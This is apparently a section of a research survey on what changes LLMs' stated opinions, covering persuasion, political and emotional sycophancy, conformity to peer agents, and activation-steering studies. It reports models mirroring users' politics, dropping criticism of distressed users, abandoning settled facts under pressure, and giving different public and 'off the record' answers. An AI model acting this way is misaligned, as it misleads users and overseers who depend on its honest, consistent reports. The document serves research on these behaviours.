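Neither people nor models respond only to good reasons, so it helps to know whether the same arguments move them. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, took 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite challenges and mark the replies that changed their view. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's view and the other hadn't. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately.

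Agreement with the real posters, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Because half the replies had succeeded, this means these two models matched the poster about 54% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted too many replies, about 84% of those that had worked and 75% of those that hadn't. GLM-4.7 accepted too few, about 38% and 27%.

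Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both people and models. Replies that brought in material the original post hadn't mentioned made people more likely to change their view, but models less likely. The models' preference for replies that stay close to the post is hard to defend as good judgement, because new material ought to move someone who has already thought about the familiar points. Models also gave less weight than people to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility.

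This comparison is seriously limited because a model playing a Reddit user is predicting what someone else would do. When Chen and colleagues explicitly asked the models to make that prediction as outside observers, every model became harder to persuade. People would also often be wrong about a stranger's reaction, and a reply can fail simply because the poster didn't read it properly. The low kappas are a good reason not to use models as stand-ins for people in studies of persuasion, but they are weaker evidence about what would change a model's own answer.

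### Knowing the user's politics

A user's party is the clearest case of an irrelevant influence on a model's view, since it gives no reason for or against a policy. Yıldırım (2026) reported in *Yapay zeka modelleri kullanıcıların siyasi görüşlerine göre yanıtlarını değiştirebiliyor*, an October article for the Turkish news site Ensonhaber, that 21 AI models adapt their political answers to the user. The finding comes from *LLMs are ideological chameleons* (Soares, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), published in *Scientific Reports* in May.

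Soares and colleagues used 56 pairs of opposing statements about Brazilian politics. Three language models wrote the pairs, and the researchers kept only those for which three other models agreed on which statement was left-wing and which was right-wing. The 21 models tested rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The system prompt was either empty or a single sentence saying that the user identified with the left or with the right. A model's position is its average rating of the right-wing statements minus its average rating of the left-wing ones, which gives a number between −4 and +4.

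With no information about the user, 20 of the 21 models scored left of zero. When given information about the user's politics, all 21 moved towards the user's side, and most ended up right of zero for a right-wing user. The movement was often larger than the differences between models. It was greatest on the economy and public security, and smallest on corruption and democratic institutions. Answers barely varied across repeated runs, so noise isn't a plausible explanation for the movement.

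The ranking of models is less trustworthy. Llama 3.1 8B moved least, but it agreed with more than 90% of the statements in every condition. A model that agrees with both halves of each pair gets a position near zero and stays there, and agreeing with both is itself a fault. La Banca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization*, an article from the agency that funded the study, nevertheless presents Llama as the model that altered its answers least to suit users. La Banca also writes that the models leave out facts and opinions the user wouldn't like, which the study can't show because it allowed only a one-phrase rating and discarded any reply with extra text.

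A model might also take a lone sentence about the user's politics as an instruction to write for that user. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) partly addresses this problem by putting the information in a biography. Every model with enough usable answers moved left for a user described as liberal and right for one described as conservative. Stated ideology had a much larger effect than race, gender, age or education. Switching a question's loaded terms from those favoured by one side to those favoured by the other also moved answers, by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. A political premise built into the question moved them by 1.14 points.

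Neither result shows that the models make people more partisan. Yıldırım quotes Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam, who warns against assuming that they do and thinks chatbots could also help people consider other views. Soares and colleagues sent every question separately, with no account history, so personalised answers in real accounts may differ.

### A user who is lonely or upset

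Someone's loneliness isn't relevant to whether they treated a friend badly, though it may well affect how to tell them. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each model first evaluated the post as an account of somebody else's actions. The researchers used five differently worded prompts for this and took the majority verdict. The model then received the same post as an ordinary message from a user.

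Between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) of the critical verdicts disappeared when it was the user who had behaved badly. Changes in the other direction were rare. This comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the prompt included no instruction when the user was at fault but asked for an evaluation in the other case. A reply that only sympathises therefore counts as finding no fault, even if the model would have criticised the user when asked.

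The effect of emotion is easier to isolate because the researchers compared replies to the same message with and without a note about how the user had been feeling. On average, the share of critical verdicts that models dropped was 12.9 percentage points higher when the note said the user was lonely, 10.3 points higher for distress and 7.8 points higher for joy. Because even joy raised the share, a good part of the effect may come from mentioning feelings at all. Claude changed little when the note was in the system prompt, but it dropped 16 points more of its critical verdicts when users had said in the conversation that they were distressed.

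Li and colleagues also used 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions. The models rarely switched from disagreeing with a post to agreeing with it. When the user was sad or angry, the models tended to stop taking a position and talk about something less contentious. A note that the user was angry raised the share of disagreements that GPT-4o dropped in this way by 63 percentage points. This figure rests on a small sample, because GPT-4o had initially disagreed with fewer than 40 posts.

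Once a model knows the user is lonely, it leaves out its judgement of the action, though nothing in these results suggests that the judgement itself changes. A kind friend might do the same for an evening but can bring it up the next week, which a model with no memory of the conversation can't do.

### Settled facts

It is often hard to say whether a change of view on a contested question was justified. Settled facts avoid this problem, because no honest argument should persuade a model that the Earth is flat. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tried to persuade six older models to abandon correct answers to general-knowledge and medical questions, as well as judgements about whether a text was hateful. After each of four persuasive messages, they asked the question again separately, so that a polite concession wouldn't count as a change of answer.

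GPT-4o-mini resisted on 84% of the general-knowledge questions but only 43% of the medical ones. Llama 3.2 3B resisted on fewer than 5% of either, and usually gave way at the first message. Asking models to state their confidence made them give way sooner. Larger models did not always resist more, as Qwen 2.5 averaged 49% with 7 billion weights and 33% with 72 billion. This last comparison is doubtful because the score subtracts only answers that went from right to wrong. A question that a model got wrong from the start counts as resisted, so a less knowledgeable model can look more robust.

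A model that never changes any answer would also get full marks on the same score. Training on examples of failed resistance raised GPT-4o-mini to 98.6%, but all the persuasion was towards false answers. To find out whether such training produces good judgement or stubbornness, researchers would also have to test whether the model accepts correction when it is wrong.

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) pressed language models on five facts that almost nobody doubts: that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. They call a belief "core" if so much else depends on it that a person would normally keep it even without an answer to the latest objection. The pressure consisted of appeals to the relationship with the user, general doubts about whether a model can know anything,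 and attempts to use the model's earlier concessions against it. It never included evidence about the fact itself.

They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, and found conversations in which models abandoned these facts or declined to take a position on them. Some of the newer models held out longer and rejected kinds of pressure that had worked on the older ones. Models still hold to established facts more firmly than to positions on contested questions. When the user in Nogueira and colleagues' study asked for an opinion, models almost always stood by the scientific consensus but mirrored the user on euthanasia and online betting. Some models did give way on evolution or vaccines, but only after sustained argument.

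Sokol and colleagues caution that their examples show models can be led to capitulate, but not how often this would happen in ordinary conversation. They count suspending judgement as capitulation, along with endorsing the falsehood. They don't claim that the models lack core beliefs, or to know what happens inside the network when a model gives way. They also don't show that the models give up the belief that the Earth is round as easily as a trivial one. Testing that would require putting the same pressure on a fact that nothing else depends on, such as the name of a minor character in a novel, and comparing how long the models hold each belief.

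## Audiences and groups of agents

A model is a socially situated agent when it answers in front of others, for example as a committee member, a company's negotiator, or one of several agents sharing a task. What it says can then affect relationships and reputations as well as the decision. A single partner can change a model's answer by arguing or insisting. An audience might change it without saying anything, if open disagreement would harm relationships or reputations, and a group might change it just by being unanimous.

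### The same question in public and off the record

In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model discuss a yes-or-no decision for five rounds. At each turn, a copy wrote a public statement that the other could read and an off-the-record response that the prompt described as confidential. Neither copy saw the confidential responses in later turns. A copy had the same role and the same record of earlier public statements when writing both answers, so the only difference was who would supposedly read them. The prompt didn't tell the copies to agree, persuade or win.

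In one of the three scenarios, a committee decides whether to promote a candidate who has had some visible successes but hasn't yet shown sustained, independent work at the next level. One copy plays a mid-level manager who wants documented evidence, and the other plays the senior leader sponsoring the candidate. One version of the scenario adds that this leader once secured the manager's own promotion. In one run of that version, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, playing the manager, opposed the promotion both publicly and off the record in the first round. From the second round on, it supported the promotion publicly but still opposed it off the record. In the last round, it explained off the record that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence".

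The other scenarios pair an early-career researcher with a senior co-author who wants to delay a paper, and an environmental group's policy director with a coalition chair who wants to endorse a climate bill. Each scenario had five versions. One contained only the roles. Two gave the junior a reason to agree with the senior, either a past favour or the prospect of soon depending on the senior. The last two gave the junior more reason to keep to its own side. Each of ten models ran every version five times, for 750 runs in total.

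With only the roles and no added text, the junior's public and off-the-record decisions differed in 2.8% of turns. They differed in 0.5% when the added text supported the junior's side, and in 39.9% when it made agreement useful. The senior's decisions differed in less than 3% of turns throughout. Every version included the confidential channel, so offering it isn't enough to make the decisions differ. Mentioning social consequences isn't enough either, since two of the texts that supported the junior's side also warned that open opposition could harm the junior's standing, and the decisions still rarely differed.

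The reported standard error of 1.3 points on the 39.9% assumes that the 1,500 turns are independent, but they come from 300 conversations. The real uncertainty could be about twice as large, which is still small compared with the difference between 3% and 40%. Comparisons between models are less certain, because each figure for one model and one version is based on 15 conversations. The table shows how often the junior sided with the senior in public, how often it did so off the record, and how often its two decisions differed.

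| Model | Past favour: public / off the record | Decisions differ | Future dependence: public / off the record | Decisions differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.7% / 6.7% | 92.0% | 97.3% / 6.7% | 90.7% |
| Grok 4 | 73.3% / 12.0% | 85.3% | 77.3% / 6.7% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.3% / 6.7% | 60.0% | 100% / 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 49.3% / 18.7% | 30.7% | 33.3% / 33.3% | 0% |
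| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12.0% / 8.0% | 20.0% | 10.7% / 26.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% / 6.7% | 9.3% | 36.0% / 26.7% | 9.3% |

Pressure can shift a model's public and off-the-record responses together, so a small difference between them doesn't show that the model resisted. Claude Opus 4.6's public and off-the-record responses differed in only 9.3% of turns, both when it had only the role and when the junior's future depended on the senior. But between those two versions, the share of responses siding with the senior rose from 1.3% to 36.0% in public and from 1.3% to 26.7% off the record.

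A large difference between public and off-the-record decisions can also arise when a model sides with the senior only off the record. Under future dependence, DeepSeek V3.2 sided with the senior more often off the record than in public. With a past favour, Grok 4's public and off-the-record rates of agreement add up to exactly the share of turns in which its decisions differed, which suggests that it opposed the senior in public whenever it agreed off the record. In one such response, Grok said off the record that it supported the promotion out of gratitude, despite its public emphasis on formal criteria.

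### Whether the off-the-record answer is more honest

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues treat the off-the-record response only as a second output to compare with the first. They reject the reading that the model has a real view, which it admits in confidence and hides in public. A confidential note also has an imagined reader, and it is a familiar kind of text with its own conventions. A model's training data must include many examples of officials whose memoirs differ from what they said in meetings.

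The prompt also supplied much of the supposed real view. In the promotion and climate scenarios, the junior's role description says that, judging purely on the merits, it would be inclined to delay. An off-the-record "do not promote" may therefore just repeat the instructions. The experiment tests whether a model keeps to a position it has been given, and provides little evidence about any opinion the model already had.

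The confidential explanations should also be interpreted carefully. When Flash-Lite explained its vote, the transcript already showed its character voting for the promotion, and the prompt mentioned the favour. A model could compose a plausible motive from these two facts. The explanation is probably right about the cause, since the comparison between versions shows that texts like the one about the favour cause public agreement. But this doesn't show that the model weighed loyalty against evidence when it wrote the public statement.

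Most seriously, the model may just be playing its role well, as it may when it makes choices for a Reddit post. A manager who votes the way a career benefactor wants is a believable character. The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 would then reflect how they interpret the role more than how independent they are. Researchers could test this by removing the role and using a position that the model takes when asked directly. They could also keep the favour but make the character an external auditor, whose role calls for independence. Even if the model is only playing its role, though, someone who sent it to vote on their behalf would still have the wrong vote recorded.

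### Learning from others and yielding to them

In these scenarios the other participant has power over the junior. People also follow a group that has no power over them, which may be sensible or may be conformity, meaning that they move towards a position because others hold it. Suppose a model thinks its answer to a two-option question has an 80% chance of being right, and seven peers all choose the other option. If each peer is right 70% of the time and they err independently, the odds in favour of the model's answer fall from 4 to

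4 × (0.3/0.7)⁷ ≈ 0.01

and the model should switch. If the seven are copies that always make the same mistakes, they count as one witness. The odds then fall only to 4 × 0.3/0.7 ≈ 1.7, a 63% chance of being right, and the model should keep its answer.

How often a model switches its answer therefore doesn't show whether it is learning from its peers or yielding to them, unless the experiment also varies who the peers are or whether they are right. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) varies whether they are right. Its benchmark, BenchForm, has 3,299 multiple-choice questions, most of which test reasoning. A model answers each question alone, then again after six other agents have answered. When the six were wrong, five large models gave wrong answers to an average of 23.5% of the questions they had answered correctly alone. This rose to 31.3% when the six had been right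 in earlier rounds.

The highest rate, 47.2%, came from the reverse arrangement, in which the six had been wrong in earlier rounds but now gave the right answer. Weng and colleagues call this a conformity rate too, although a model that answers wrongly here is departing from the group. It is reasonable for a model to distrust agents with a poor record, but not to let that distrust override a correct answer it can work out alone.

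BenchForm also measures how often a model benefits from peers who are right. Qwen2 7B corrected 98.7% of its mistakes after hearing the right answer, but it also went wrong on 95.3% of the questions it had answered correctly after hearing a wrong one, so it followed its peers almost regardless of whether they were right. For Qwen2 72B the figures were 56.1% and 28.9%, which looks more like learning. Part of the gap between the two rates may arise because a model is less sure of its wrong answers and gives them up more easily. Giving way when unsure is a good policy, but it doesn't show that the model can recognise a better answer.

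### When only the label changes

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after others in the room had all given an obviously wrong answer. They repeated the wrong answer about 32% of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) adapted the design for 12 open models, using nine tasks that included a text version of Asch's lines, science questions and logic puzzles. In each trial, seven peers all gave the same wrong answer. When the models had no information about who the peers were, they switched from their own answer to the peers' in 13.3% of trials.

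The researchers then told the model which group it and its peers belonged to. The groups were AI systems and humans, different model families, or the arbitrary "Group Blue" and "Group Green". Averaged over the three kinds of group, models followed a wrong majority from their own group in 16.7% of trials and one from the other group in 7.6%. For the colour groups, the rates were 16.4% and 4.2%. A group's colour has no bearing on the length of a line, so learning can't explain this 12-point gap.

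People show the same effect more strongly. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Dominic Abrams and others in which conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the majority belonged to the participant's own group, and fell to 8% when it belonged to another. The levels are only loosely comparable, because most of the models' tasks didn't involve judging lines. One small model, Llama 3.2 3B, also conformed in 40.8% of the trials without labels, while the other 11 averaged about 11%.

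A label naming a model's family is somewhat informative, because models from the same family are likely to share training data and mistakes, so their agreement should count for less. The tested models instead gave it more weight, following a majority from their own family in 16.4% of trials and a majority of GPT models in only 6.9%. When the other group was human, models did not follow it significantly less often than they followed an unlabelled majority. Soffer and colleagues suggest that post-training rewards deference to people, or that models already assumed the unlabelled participants were human.

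In Asch's experiments, a single ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Among the models, an ally from the same group as the wrong majority made almost no difference. When the majority belonged to the model's own group, a right answer from an ally in the other group raised conformity to 21.4% because of the group the ally belonged to.

Reasoning before answering helped more, halving conformity to 6.7% when there were no labels. Most of the differences between groups were no longer significant. A small difference remained for the colours, where conformity was 8.0% with the model's own group and 4.8% with the other.

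### How many opponents it takes

Yielding is easy to identify when a question has a right answer, but a model may defer more readily on questions of value. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) put 45 yes-or-no questions about green energy, mandatory vaccination and responsible AI to Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each prompt told the model what it had "previously" answered and what share of its ten peers had answered the opposite, gave no reasons for the peers' answers, and then asked for a final answer.

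The chance that a model switched its answer followed an S-shaped curve. It stayed low while few peers disagreed, rose steeply as more did, and levelled off near certainty. On green energy, the share of disagreeing peers at which Gemini became more likely than not to switch ranged from 62% to 93%, depending on the type of question and the starting answer. For GPT-4o-mini, the share was 40% to 50%, so a minority was sometimes enough. Such regular curves are consistent with a conditional disposition, in which the chance of switching depends on the share of peers who disagree.

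The curves can reflect the model's own leaning as well as peer pressure, because the researchers assigned the starting answer. When asked whether it valued green energy, Gemini gave up a "yes" only when 85% of its peers disagreed, but gave up a "no" at 63%. We would expect that from a model that already leans towards "yes". The pattern reversed for questions about attitudes, where the thresholds were 63% for "yes" and 93% for "no". Mehdizadeh and Hilbert see this as a bias towards negative views. But these questions asked about the model's "feeling" towards green energy, and post-training often teaches assistants to deny having feelings, which would also make "no" easier to keep.

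They also put 100 agents into networks in which each agent saw the answers of those it was connected to. They asked each agent whether it felt positive about green energy because of its financial benefits. When 20% of the agents began with "yes", every network quickly became unanimous in every run. When 20% began with "no", a network in which every agent saw all the others never became unanimous.

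The thresholds explain the difference. In the fully connected network, an agent in the minority sees about 80% disagreement. That is well above the 55% at which Gemini gives up a "yes" on this question, but below the 95% at which it gives up a "no". With the same thresholds, whether a minority survives can also depend on which agents see each other's answers. In a simple lattice, where agents saw only their neighbours, every run that began with a "no" minority still ended in unanimity. Some of the "no" agents probably had very few neighbours who agreed with them, and each one that switched left its "no" neighbours more isolated.

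### Persuaders in a network

Agents on a real platform also argue, repost and choose what to pass on. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulations of this kind on 55 policy statements, using four GPT and Gemini models. Each network had 18 to 42 members, connected like small groups of real Twitter users. In half the runs, one agent was instructed to argue for the statement. In the other half, a second agent argued against it.

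After each of ten rounds, the researchers asked every other agent for its position on a seven-point scale. If pₖ is the probability that the model gives to point k, the agent's score is

b = Σ pₖ(k − 1)/6

which runs from 0 (fully against) to 1 (fully in favour). They also asked the model the same question with no persona and no network, to find its default position.

One persuader generally moved the average away from the model's default and towards the persuader's side. With two opposed persuaders, the average ended much closer to the default. Many individual agents were still unsettled, and 57.8% of GPT-4o's trajectories started near neutral and swung back and forth, about three times the share with one persuader. The average seems to settle near the default when the pressures roughly balance. This is good evidence that models bring their own leanings into a group, although a single persuader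 can overcome them.

The simulation's design may partly explain the size of these movements. After each round, it rewrote an agent's persona to match the agent's latest score, so an agent that had drifted towards agreement then received a persona describing it as someone who agreed. This feedback could make a temporary shift last.

When two persuaders competed, agents tended to move towards whichever persuader's posts they saw. Posts relayed by other agents were less strongly associated with movement, but on all four models, relayed posts from the persuader opposing the statement were associated with a shift against it. Only 0.18% of the agents' messages announced a reversal and 12.4% softened a position, so someone who read only the posts would have missed much of the movement.

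GPT-4o's own lean also shows in a town debate simulated by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Preset Identities*. Thirty residents discussed a waste incinerator, with ten starting at each of positions 1, 4 and 7 on a scale from 1 (economic growth) to 7 (environmental protection). When they had nobody to talk to, they still ended an average of 0.84 points from their assigned positions, and the neutral residents leaned towards the environment. The most effective campaign, a factual case for the environment, raised the average movement to 1.30 points, about two thirds of which would have appeared without a campaign.

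Some residents accepted part of an argument without changing sides. In separate interviews, eight environmental advocates who had heard an emotional appeal about jobs moved from 7 to 6. They acknowledged the economic concern but rated their trust in the speaker at only 3 out of 7. They may have learned from the appeal without yielding to it, since the concern was relevant and they kept their overall preference. The one-point move is weaker evidence, because GPT-4o drifted away from assigned positions anyway.

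### Groups that judge differently from their members

Discussion can change a judgement even when nobody sets out to persuade. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models moral dilemmas in which harming one person would benefit more people. Each model rated the acceptability of the harmful act from 1 to 7, first alone and then in a group of two or three copies of itself, which discussed the dilemma for up to six rounds and tried to agree.

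Groups of models rated harm as more acceptable than models answering alone did when the harm was direct and personal, as when someone pushes a person to their death to save five others. In the researchers' statistical model, group discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.594). Ratings did not change significantly for impersonal dilemmas, such as those about flipping a switch. The shift was largest for Gemma 3, while GPT-4.1 shifted significantly only in groups of three.

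The copies had the same weights, so no member knew anything that the others didn't. In the calculation about seven peers, their agreement would add almost nothing. Still, a model that has read its own arguments from another speaker judges differently from one working alone, and testing a single model won't predict the group's verdict. Extra reasoning could also explain some of the shift, since a group writes far more before its final rating than one model does. Comparing the groups with a single model that writes and reviews several rounds of its own arguments would separate the effect of extra reasoning from the effect of another speaker.

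People in groups also become more willing to accept harm for the greater good. Keshmirian and colleagues cite research that attributes this to people giving more weight to consequences. The models showed a similar shift for different reasons. Some gave less weight to moral rules, and others became more impartial between strangers and people close to the decision-maker. A simulation could therefore reproduce the human result on these dilemmas but fail on new ones where consequences, rules and impartiality favor different choices.

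### Conversations that settle into a pattern

When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk freely, more than 90% of their conversations move from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" state, as Ko and Geiping (2026) recount in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. They tested whether other models have similar habits by running 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, pairing models with copies of themselves and with one another. They converted each reply into a point described by 384 numbers, with similar texts close together, and compared where the debates ended.

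Each model debating itself tended to finish in its own region. The regions persisted when the researchers removed the instructions to support or oppose the topic. In pairs of different models, the final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model had debated itself. The pull was unequal. If A and B are the points where two models end when each debates itself, and M is where the first model ends in the mixed debate, its movement towards its partner is

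α = (M − A)·(B − A) / |B − A|²

A value of 0 means the model did not move toward its partner, and 1 means it moved the full distance. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.665 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.266. Small positive values don't prove influence, because if A happens to be unusually far from B, a repeat with no partner would also tend to land closer to B.

The regions reflect style as well as opinion. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than other models, and its partners began to do the same. To measure opinions separately, Ko and Geiping had the models answer a questionnaire after every turn. Without assigned sides, Grok 4.1 settled in the supportive half of the scale and Claude Haiku slightly below the middle. With assigned sides, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models often drifted towards neutral, and some GPT models assigned to oppose a statement came to support it. Grok stayed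 firmly supportive, though its replies could become more like those of the other side, so models that begin to sound alike may still disagree.

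## Explanations and measurements inside the network

The models in Trhlik and colleagues' study ranked outcomes in almost the same order whether they were writing a news article or a school essay, but those in Soares and colleagues' study changed their answers when the prompt revealed the user's politics. An explanation of models' opinions has to account for both results. The main explanations predict much of the same behaviour, so some researchers have begun to look inside the network for evidence that would distinguish between them.

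### What might lie behind a stated opinion

In the game of 20 questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) discusses a game in which a chatbot is supposed to think of the object. The chatbot never settles on an object unless it writes one down somewhere. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and when the user gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well.

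Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot's character works the same way. The text so far could have come from many speakers, and each new line rules some of them out. They call this a superposition of characters and hold that there is no authentic voice underneath. However, they focus on models before reinforcement learning, so it remains unclear how much post-training changes this.

An experiment with jokes and C++ code led Kovač and colleagues to a similar view. They prefer the term "perspective" to "character" because a log file has a perspective but no character behind it. On either account, a model's position on euthanasia depends on what the context suggests about the source of the text. Two contexts will produce the same position only if the sources they suggest would agree on the issue.

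*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives post-training a larger role. Pre-training teaches the network to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. For instance, models trained to insert security flaws into code also start expressing a desire to harm people, presumably because someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, writing it no longer suggests malice, and the broader change doesn't appear. This account predicts that opinions will stay steady while the Assistant is speaking and change when the context brings in another character.

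The orderly utilities that Mazeika and colleagues found suggest that a model may also have general values of its own, which become more coherent as it becomes more capable. If so, these values should appear whichever character the model plays, and more clearly in stronger models.

The persona selection account is compatible with general values of this kind, because Marks and colleagues leave open whether anything besides the Assistant has goals. On one extreme view, the network is an alien agent, often drawn as a monster called a shoggoth, that plays the Assistant to serve its own goals. On the opposite view, the network resembles an operating system that runs characters and has no goals of its own. On an intermediate view, post-training might create a simple mechanism for choosing characters. A model trained to keep users engaged could switch to whichever character holds the user's attention,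 even if none of the characters has engagement as a goal.

In one of their experiments, a user's message said that a coin flip would decide between calculating a dice probability (heads) and planning to poison a city's water supply (tails). The message broke off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the experiment, the model before post-training typically gave each outcome about 50%.

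The Assistant's preferences affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. Either an agent behind the mask or the Assistant's traits carrying over into everything the network writes could explain this, and Marks and colleagues don't think the result shows which is right. The choice between dice and mass poisoning is also far more lopsided than any contested question.

### Whether "belief" is the right word

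Marks and colleagues attribute beliefs to the Assistant, much as a reader attributes them to a character in a novel, but are wary of attributing them to the network. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) urges caution about using the word "belief" even for a whole chatbot. Suppose Bob and a chatbot are both asked which country lies south of Rwanda, and both answer Burundi. Bob can look at a map or ask someone who knows, and correct himself if he is wrong, whereas the network at the core of the chatbot models which words are likely to follow which. Shanahan argues that something can hold beliefs about the world we share only if it can update its beliefs in light of evidence from that world.

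Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explains that this argument was about when the word "belief" is appropriate, in response to readers who took it to mean that a language model is only a word predictor and could never have beliefs. The word fits best when the believer can check the facts, as a person can look to see whether a pot is full. It therefore fits a system better as the system gains vision, web search, the ability to run code, or a body. By this standard, an agent that uses tools is a better candidate than the question-answering chatbot of 2022. The standard suits factual beliefs better than opinions, though, because two people can look at the same evidence about euthanasia and still disagree.

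The usual reply is interpretationism, a view associated with the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, which holds that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies this view to models that produce names for new things, and argues that beliefs and intentions explain this behaviour more easily than implementation details do. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that whether a system has beliefs also depends on how it is disposed to act under a related view, which holds that beliefs are dispositions to behave.

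If that is the test, the experiments on stated opinions and conduct are relevant. Models' preferences predicted their advice about donations but not the quality of their writing, so attributing desires to them predicts only some of the behaviour tested, which is an odd pattern for a desire.

Interpretation is also harder with models than with animals. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), we can infer what a dog believes about unattended food because we know roughly what dogs want. We are unsure of both a model's drives and its beliefs, so several combinations of the two may explain the same reply. In an ordinary conversation there is also no firm line between what a model says and what it does, so we can't use the best check we have for people, which is to compare their words with their actions.

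In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs" to discuss the behaviour without settling whether the beliefs are genuine. He attributes them to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to the whole model. The entities in two conversations with the same model could therefore hold opposite quasi-beliefs about gun control without either being inconsistent. This is a sensible description of what one user meets, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know what the model will tell a million users.

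### Directions in activation space

As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers treat each list as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the points for one kind of reply tend to lie to one side of the points for another kind, the line from one group's average to the other's gives a direction that distinguishes them.

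Suppose a layer produced only two numbers. Ordinary assistant replies average (4, 5) and replies in the voice of some other character average (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so a direction of length 1 is v = (0.6, 0.8). To see how far a reply with activations h lies along the direction, multiply the matching numbers and add them up:

h · v = 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂

The ordinary average scores 6.4 and the other characters' average scores 1.4. A new reply at (3, 2) scores 3.4, which is closer to the other characters. Researchers can also use logistic regression to find a direction, the combination of activations that best sorts labelled examples into two groups.

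A score like this shows only that the direction correlates with some property of the replies. To test whether the direction influences the replies, researchers use steering: they add a multiple of v to the activations while the model is writing and see what changes. With either method, researchers name a direction after the examples they used to find it, so one named for separating true answers from false ones might instead separate answers the model is supposed to give from answers it isn't.

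### Leaving the default character

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B for the direction that separates a model's default character from the others it can play. With another model's help, they drew up 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and five prompts for each. The three models answered 240 questions under every prompt, including one about how they view people who take credit for others' work.

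The researchers removed replies that didn't stay in the role, then averaged the activations for each role. The Assistant Axis is the average activations for the default Assistant minus the average for the roles the models had fully adopted. The axis closely resembles the direction along which the roles vary most, which has reviewers and consultants towards one end and bards and ghosts towards the other. The default Assistant is almost at the extreme of the reviewers' end.

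Steering away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that it was a language model developed in China. With steering, it said it was born in São Paulo. Lu and colleagues also steered two models that hadn't had post-training. Steering these towards the Assistant end produced more text in the voice of therapists and consultants. This supports the idea that post-training builds the Assistant from helpful human characters that the network has already learned.

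The researchers had other models play users to see which conversations move a model along the axis. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. Helping with coding and writing moved all three models only slightly from the default. Conversations that resembled therapy, or in which the user pressed the model about its own awareness, moved them far towards the other end.

The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% in how far that reply had moved from the one before. Drift therefore looks more like a response to what the user has just written than a gradual loss of character. A request for a checklist should return the model to its Assistant persona, at least in conversations of this length.

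In a separate test, models that had moved further from the Assistant tended to give more harmful answers to the next question (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). But distance doesn't fully predict harm, because the axis doesn't identify which character has replaced the default one. The angel and demon characters are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues didn't track opinions on contested questions, so their results don't show whether a model that drifts in a conversation about grief also changes its position on immigration.

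### Holding a model in place

Lu and colleagues tried to limit drift with a method they call activation capping. Despite the name, it sets a minimum. If a reply's score on the axis falls below a threshold τ, the method raises it to τ, and otherwise it leaves the activations alone:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

In the two-number example with τ = 6, the reply that scored 3.4 gets an extra 2.6 along v, which moves it from (3, 2) to about (4.6, 4.1). A reply that scored 6.4 does not move. For the real models, the researchers set the threshold at the 25th percentile of scores in their role-playing data. They capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

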